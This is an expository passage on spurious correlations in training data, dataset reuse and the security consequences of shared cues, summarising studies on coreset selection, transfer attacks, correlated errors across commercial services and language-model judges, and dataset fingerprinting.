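In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five measures of example difficulty and five ways of selecting examples on ten datasets with known cues. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data, with difficulty measured by the network's error early in training. In UrbanCars, the background, a nearby object or both correlate with the type of car.

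| Dataset | Random | Group-balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| UrbanCars, background cue | 44.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 15.6 |
| UrbanCars, object cue | 52.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| UrbanCars, both cues | 16.8 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 43.2 |

Group balancing beat random selection on seven of the ten datasets, but did worse on both text datasets in the table. Keeping the easiest examples was usually harmful because the cue agrees with the label in most of them.

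Dharmasiri and colleagues also measured each coreset's bias level, which is the largest value of P(a | y) ÷ P(a) over all attributes a and labels y. In the portrait example, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 before balancing and 1 afterwards. A lower bias level did not reliably make the trained model more robust. In very small coresets with the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random. One possible reason is that the hardest examples include mislabelled or very unusual pictures. Mulchandani and Kim's results suggest another, since models learn the cue best from hard examples that contain it.

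The UrbanCars rows show how much harder two cues are to deal with than one. UrbanCars comes from a 2023 paper by Zhiheng Li and colleagues, whose title compares the problem to whac-a-mole because mitigating one shortcut amplifies others. Gradient starvation is one reason to expect this. Once the builder balances a dominant background, the model may start to rely on another cue, such as the nearby object, instead of the car.

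### Separating the cue from the object without group labels

Most measures of difficulty give each example a single score, so an unusual bird can get the same score as an ordinary bird on the wrong background. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained two networks to score these two kinds of difficulty separately.

The first network gives more weight to examples it already predicts well, which drives it towards the cue. The second trains with the first network's log-probabilities added to its own output scores. It gains little by learning what the first already predicts, so it has to learn something else, ideally the core feature. Each network scores an example by its average loss over training.

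An example that was hard for the first network probably lacks the usual cue. The method selects these examples first, then uses the second network's scores to fill the rest of its quota from the others. For small selections, it spreads these choices across levels of difficulty to keep the set varied. Fazla and Hashemi then trained an ordinary network on the selected 10% of the data. The table compares this network's worst-group accuracy with that of networks trained on all the data, with either the classes or the groups balanced.

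| Dataset | All data, classes balanced | All data, groups balanced | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.15 | 89.98 | 91.91 |
| Coloured MNIST | 56.61 | 81.46 | 83.37 |
| MetaShift | 73.15 | 75.69 | 79.40 |
| UrbanCars, background cue | 66.00 | 74.53 | 84.27 |

The selected 10% gave better results than group balancing on all four datasets, without using group labels. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 97.97% with class balancing to 92.83%. A random group-balanced selection of the same size did slightly better on that dataset, with a worst-group accuracy of 92.67%, but it needed group labels.

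The method depends on networks learning the cue before the core feature. In Fazla and Hashemi's theory for very wide networks, this happens when

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the core feature, and α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the cue has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 60%, it has to be more than five times as strong, so the first network might learn the object instead. The theory also assumes that most examples in each class have the cue, which excludes the glasses that only 10% of the men wore.

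The method doesn't require the cue to be visible, so it might find the trace of a scanner that most hospitals with sick patients use. But it needs to select examples where the cue and the label disagree, and there are hardly any of these for a non-robust feature that agrees with the label in almost every natural photograph.

### Testing a repaired dataset

ObjectNet keeps its test set separate from any training set, because test images from the same source as the training images would contain the same cues. Each image has a red border one pixel wide to help people find copies that leak into training data. Users have to remove the border before testing.

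Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) follows earlier work in using it as the primary one. This measure covers only groups that someone has defined, so a model can score well and still rely on a cue that nobody labelled. Mulchandani and Kim add that, with many classes, a low score might also mean that the object is hard to learn. They therefore count how often a model gives an image the label of another class whose cue appears in the image.

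Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and recommended choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the task. Baselines also vary. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before any repair ranged from 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues to 81.15% for Fazla and Hashemi, who balanced the classes. Gains are therefore hard to compare unless both methods started from the same baseline.

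None of these repair studies reports adversarial transfer among its main results. Moayeri and colleagues measured both robustness to small perturbations and reliance on backgrounds, but they mostly changed the training method and didn't test transfer. No study seems to have repaired a dataset and then measured both worst-group accuracy and the transfer of small perturbations between models trained on it.

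Such a study would train several architectures on the original data and on the repaired data, then compare their worst-group accuracy and attack transfer under the same perturbation budget. It would also need to train them on a random subset of the original data, the same size as the repaired set, to separate the effect of the repair from the effect of having less data. Improving worst-group accuracy does not necessarily reduce attack transfer. Moayeri and colleagues' tints protected networks against small perturbations, so removing a strong visible cue could make transferred attacks more successful.

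## What reusing the same datasets does to security

A dataset builder who leaves a spurious cue in the data passes it on to everyone who later trains on it. Suppose three companies each train a product on the portraits in which most of the women have light backdrops. The companies share no code, but a white wall behind the subject may cause errors in all three products. An attacker who finds the cue in one product, or in the data, can try it on the others with almost no extra work.

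After a public dataset is corrected, products already trained on it keep the flaw. Each company has to learn of the correction and then, as the deletion tests by Yang and colleagues suggest, retrain its model from scratch.

### A few datasets in many projects

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how heavily machine-learning research depends on a few datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use. For each research task, such as face recognition, they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

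The median coefficient across tasks was 0.60 in 2020. A task with five datasets would have that value if they accounted for 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of uses. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, though less in language processing. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the catalogue.

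Researchers also reuse datasets across tasks. In the median task, 57.8% of papers used a dataset made for another task. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. A cue can remain in the data even if the labels change. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide to building datasets, gives the example of First Impressions V2, whose developers kept the recordings from an earlier version and added new labels, including one about interviews. Any pattern in the lighting or sound is still in the recordings and might also predict the new labels.

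Retracting a dataset doesn't necessarily end its use. The eight datasets that Koch and colleagues list as the most used in face recognition include two retracted ones, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M.

These figures cover research papers up to 2021, including papers that used a dataset only for testing, so they don't show how many products share training data. Developers also share data indirectly when they start from the same pretrained model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports 24 million downloads of BERT in one month of 2022. A product built on BERT can inherit what BERT learned from its training text, even if the product's developers never see that text.

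### What a public dataset gives an attacker

An attacker can train a surrogate model on the public dataset she thinks a product's developers used, or train several with different architectures and look for weaknesses they share. She does this on her own computer, so the product's owner sees no suspicious activity before the attack. She may not need a surrogate, since Tramèr and colleagues fooled several models with perturbations computed from class averages. She can find a visible cue, such as a backdrop, by looking through the pictures.

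The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on whether the attacker has the right dataset. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, point out that most studies of transfer give the attacker the same training data and classes as the target. They consider this unrealistic, because companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data. The objection is weaker where developers rely on a few public datasets, since the attacker then has few to choose from.

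To test what happens when the attacker's data differs from the target's, they trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, one as the surrogate and one as the target. They varied how many classes the two training sets shared and what fraction of the images in those classes appeared in both. They kept the size of each training set fixed and measured success by how much the attack lowered the target's accuracy. The table shows how success correlated with each kind of overlap.

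| Dataset | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Sharing more images clearly helped the attacker on the two datasets with 100 classes, but not on CIFAR-10. Some of the odd results may be noise. The CIFAR-100 experiment covered 25 combinations of overlap, and a correlation of −0.31 among 25 averages could easily occur by chance. Results also varied more from run to run when the networks shared few classes, partly because the test then covered fewer images.

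Richards and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they changed the attack. They hid random subsets of the surrogate's classes while computing each perturbation and averaged the results, so that the perturbation didn't depend on a class the target might lack. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the attack's success then rose with the proportion of shared images and hardly depended on the number of shared classes.

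The perturbations were very large, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is more than 75 grey levels out of 255, so the results may not apply to imperceptible attacks. The two networks' training sets had no images in common, but both came from the same original collection. The experiment therefore measures what an attacker loses by having different examples, but not what she would lose if the target's developers had collected their data independently.

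### Three models and one vote

A developer might hope to avoid a weakness in one model by training three and taking a majority vote. Suppose each model errs on 5% of inputs in a task with two possible answers. The vote is wrong whenever at least two models are. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7% of the time. If all three models err on the same inputs, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, so the two extra models add nothing.

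Most real cases fall in between. In the table, a cue misleads all three models on a certain share of inputs, and they err independently on the rest. Each model's total error rate is still 5%.

| Inputs on which the cue misleads all three | Correlation between two models' errors | Vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.19 | 1.5% |
| 3% | 0.59 | 3.1% |
| 5% | 1 | 5.0% |

Adding models to a vote can reduce independent errors but not shared ones. If a spurious cue misleads every model on 3% of inputs, a vote among a hundred of them is still wrong at least 3% of the time.

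The accuracy of a majority vote among three models depends on more than how correlated their errors are. If each model is wrong on 5% of inputs, and errors always occur in exactly two models at once, with each pair equally likely, the vote is wrong on 7.5% of inputs. That is worse than using one model, although the correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.47.

An attacker increases the risk further by choosing inputs on which the models are likely to fail. Suppose a transferred perturbation fools each of three models with a probability of 60%. Even if the models fail independently, their majority vote fails 64.8% of the time, because voting helps only when each model is right more often than wrong. An ensemble trained on one dataset may therefore add little protection, even if its members have different architectures. Shah and colleagues found that averaging networks' predictions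 also added little protection.

### People whom every system fails

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for shared errors in commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They compared three services for each of three tasks, using eleven datasets in all. The table gives results for five of them. The column for independent errors gives the product of the three services' error rates.

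| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion, FER+ | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken commands, DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands, FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Sentiment, IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Sentiment, WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

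On all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than independent errors would predict. On WAIMAI, all three services failed on more than half of the inputs that the best service got wrong. A person who gets a wrong result from one service would often gain nothing by switching to another.

Improvements to individual services did little for people whom all the services had failed. When one service improved from one year to the next, inputs that both of the others got wrong made up 27% of those it could have improved on, but only 10%, on average, of those it newly got right. Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 answers on the WAIMAI dataset between 2020 and 2021, none of them for inputs that both rivals had got wrong.

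Shared training data could cause this pattern, but so could difficult inputs or wrong labels in the test set, since all three services would be marked wrong for giving the correct answer to a mislabelled example. Toups and colleagues argue that the inputs all three services failed on were not inherently harder, because the researchers had no trouble labelling the ones from FER+ themselves. They also found that dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same cases even more than the medical models they studied. Decision-makers can therefore fail together without being trained on the same dataset.

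Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly. They call it outcome homogenisation when the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the rate at which all the models fail the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent, so a value above 1 means that failures coincide more often than they would by chance.

The researchers trained models to predict different facts about a person, such as employment and health insurance, using records of borrowers and of people in a US census survey. In one version, all the models learned from the same sample of people, while in the other, each model learned from a sample of the same size that shared no people with the others. They repeated this with logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

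Models trained on the same people's data generally had more failures in common than models trained on different people's data, although their individual error rates were nearly the same in both cases. The algorithms were also the same, so the difference must come from the data. The effect was not consistent, and it shrank as the samples grew because two large samples from one source are almost alike. Samples from independent sources might have shown a bigger difference.

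Sharing a pretrained model had a less predictable effect. Bommasani and colleagues trained networks to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Networks trained only on those photographs shared more failures than networks adapted from CLIP. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much larger training set made the adapted networks less likely to learn quirks of the celebrity photographs. The adapted networks shared more failures when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a final classifier than when they retrained all of it. Reusing a broadly trained model may remove some of the shared weaknesses that come from a small dataset, but it may also introduce others.

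### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than if they chose at random.

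The researchers then used regression to estimate which characteristics of a pair of models go with more agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, where many models are proprietary and the comparison omits architecture, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more.

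Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 13.5 points more agreement, even if they come from different developers. The corresponding increase on the Hugging Face leaderboard was 5 points.

The main regression did not include training data as a variable. Models with the same developer or base architecture probably share much of their training data, which may partly explain their extra agreement. Accurate models from different developers might agree because they learned from similar text, or because they get only the most misleading questions wrong.

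Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that act as judges by deciding which of two responses is better. Developers use such verdicts to train other models, and often combine several judges in the hope of cancelling out their errors. The researchers summarise a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ by its effective size:

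n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges based on openly available models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers, had a correlation of 0.56 and provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. A majority vote among the three would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but it was right only 93.3% of the time.

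Sharing a developer explains little of the correlation between models in this study. Among six leading models, those from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Google's own models. Adjusting for how difficult the weaker models found each comparison hardly changed the correlation on the main dataset. General difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation, though some comparisons might be difficult only for strong models. The researchers also found that one form of reward-based training slightly lowered the correlation in three small models, but they did not identify what causes the correlation.

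*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models' errors correlate even with those of a different kind of judging model. The possible causes it lists include shared training data, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the human raters, and it says its data can't distinguish between them.

Correlated errors can also lead every employer to reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each use a language model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected because they were unsuitable for the job.

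Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing one algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each member alone. But diversity isn't always worth a loss of accuracy. In one simulation where each employer could hire only one person, employers did best with the latest models from different developers, although these were more correlated than models picked at random.

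Nobody altered the inputs in these studies to deceive a model, so the results are evidence that models share mistakes, not that attacks transfer between them. An attacker could still exploit the shared mistakes by searching for ordinary inputs that a model she has gets wrong, which is how the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen, and then using them against another model.

### Identifying a dataset from a trained model

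A company that buys a model may not know which datasets it was trained on. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) propose identifying them from the correlations the model learned. Their method measures how strongly a text classifier associates each of several thousand keywords and phrases with each label. In one collection of social media posts, for example, posts containing "Monday" might often be labeled as angry, although the word itself doesn't express anger. The full table of associations serves as the model's fingerprint.

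To test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, the auditor trains a reference model on that dataset alone and correlates the two models' fingerprints. A high correlation suggests that the inspected model learned from that dataset or a very similar one.

The researchers tried this on datasets for classifying emotions, identifying a writer's native language and labelling the sections of medical abstracts. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a case where the dataset was in the training mixture scores higher than one where it wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the method scored 0.98 for emotions, about 8% above the best rival. Its advantage was largest for the medical texts. For native languages it did about 3% worse than the best rival, probably because those datasets shared fewer keywords.

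The results are good evidence that a dataset's incidental patterns carry over into trained models, even when developers mix that dataset with others. They provide less evidence about whether different architectures learn the same patterns, because every model tested was a very small language model with the same 14-million-parameter design. The fingerprint also includes legitimate associations, such as the one between "delighted" and happiness, so it doesn't measure only spurious cues.

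The auditor needs access to the model's internal values and must train the reference model from the same pretrained starting point, so the method won't work on most closed commercial models. It can also confuse two datasets with similar content, though this may not matter much for security because a similar dataset may contain the same cues. An attacker with a downloaded model could use the same test to choose data for a surrogate, so publishing a model's weights may reveal something about its training data even if the developer keeps that data private.

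### What developers who reuse data can do

Developers can record the spurious cues they know about and distribute the record with the data. A useful record would include how strongly each cue predicts each label, which models relied on it, and which earlier datasets the examples came from. A company that adopts the dataset for a new task can then check whether an old cue also predicts the new labels. If someone later discovers a flaw in one of the sources, developers can use the record to identify which products to retrain. Attackers can read a public record too, but they could also search a public dataset for the cues without it.

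Mixing independent sources weakens cues that occur in only one of them. Suppose the backdrop matches the label in 95% of portraits from one studio and 50% of those from another. In an equal mixture, it matches in 72.5% of portraits. If the second studio had the same habits as the first, the figure would stay at 95%, so adding files weakens the cue only if people collected them differently.

Mixing sources can also create a cue. If one studio supplies 90% of the women and a second studio supplies 90% of the men, any trace of the studio's camera predicts the label 90% of the time. Balancing the classes within each source prevents this.

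An ensemble may gain more if each member learns from a different source. Among the judges studied by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the weaker, openly available ones. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size on the main dataset, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

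Developers should also test on data that someone else collected in a different way, such as ObjectNet. For an ensemble, they should count how often all the members fail on the same input, because average accuracy doesn't show this. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards track correlations between models' errors, which leaderboard operators can calculate from results they already have.

Testing on separately collected data may still miss non-robust features. Developers can look for them by training surrogate models on each public dataset they used, making adversarial examples against those models, and measuring how many fool the finished product. A high rate means an outsider with the same public data could probably fool the product too, while a low rate is reassuring only about the attacks the developers tried.
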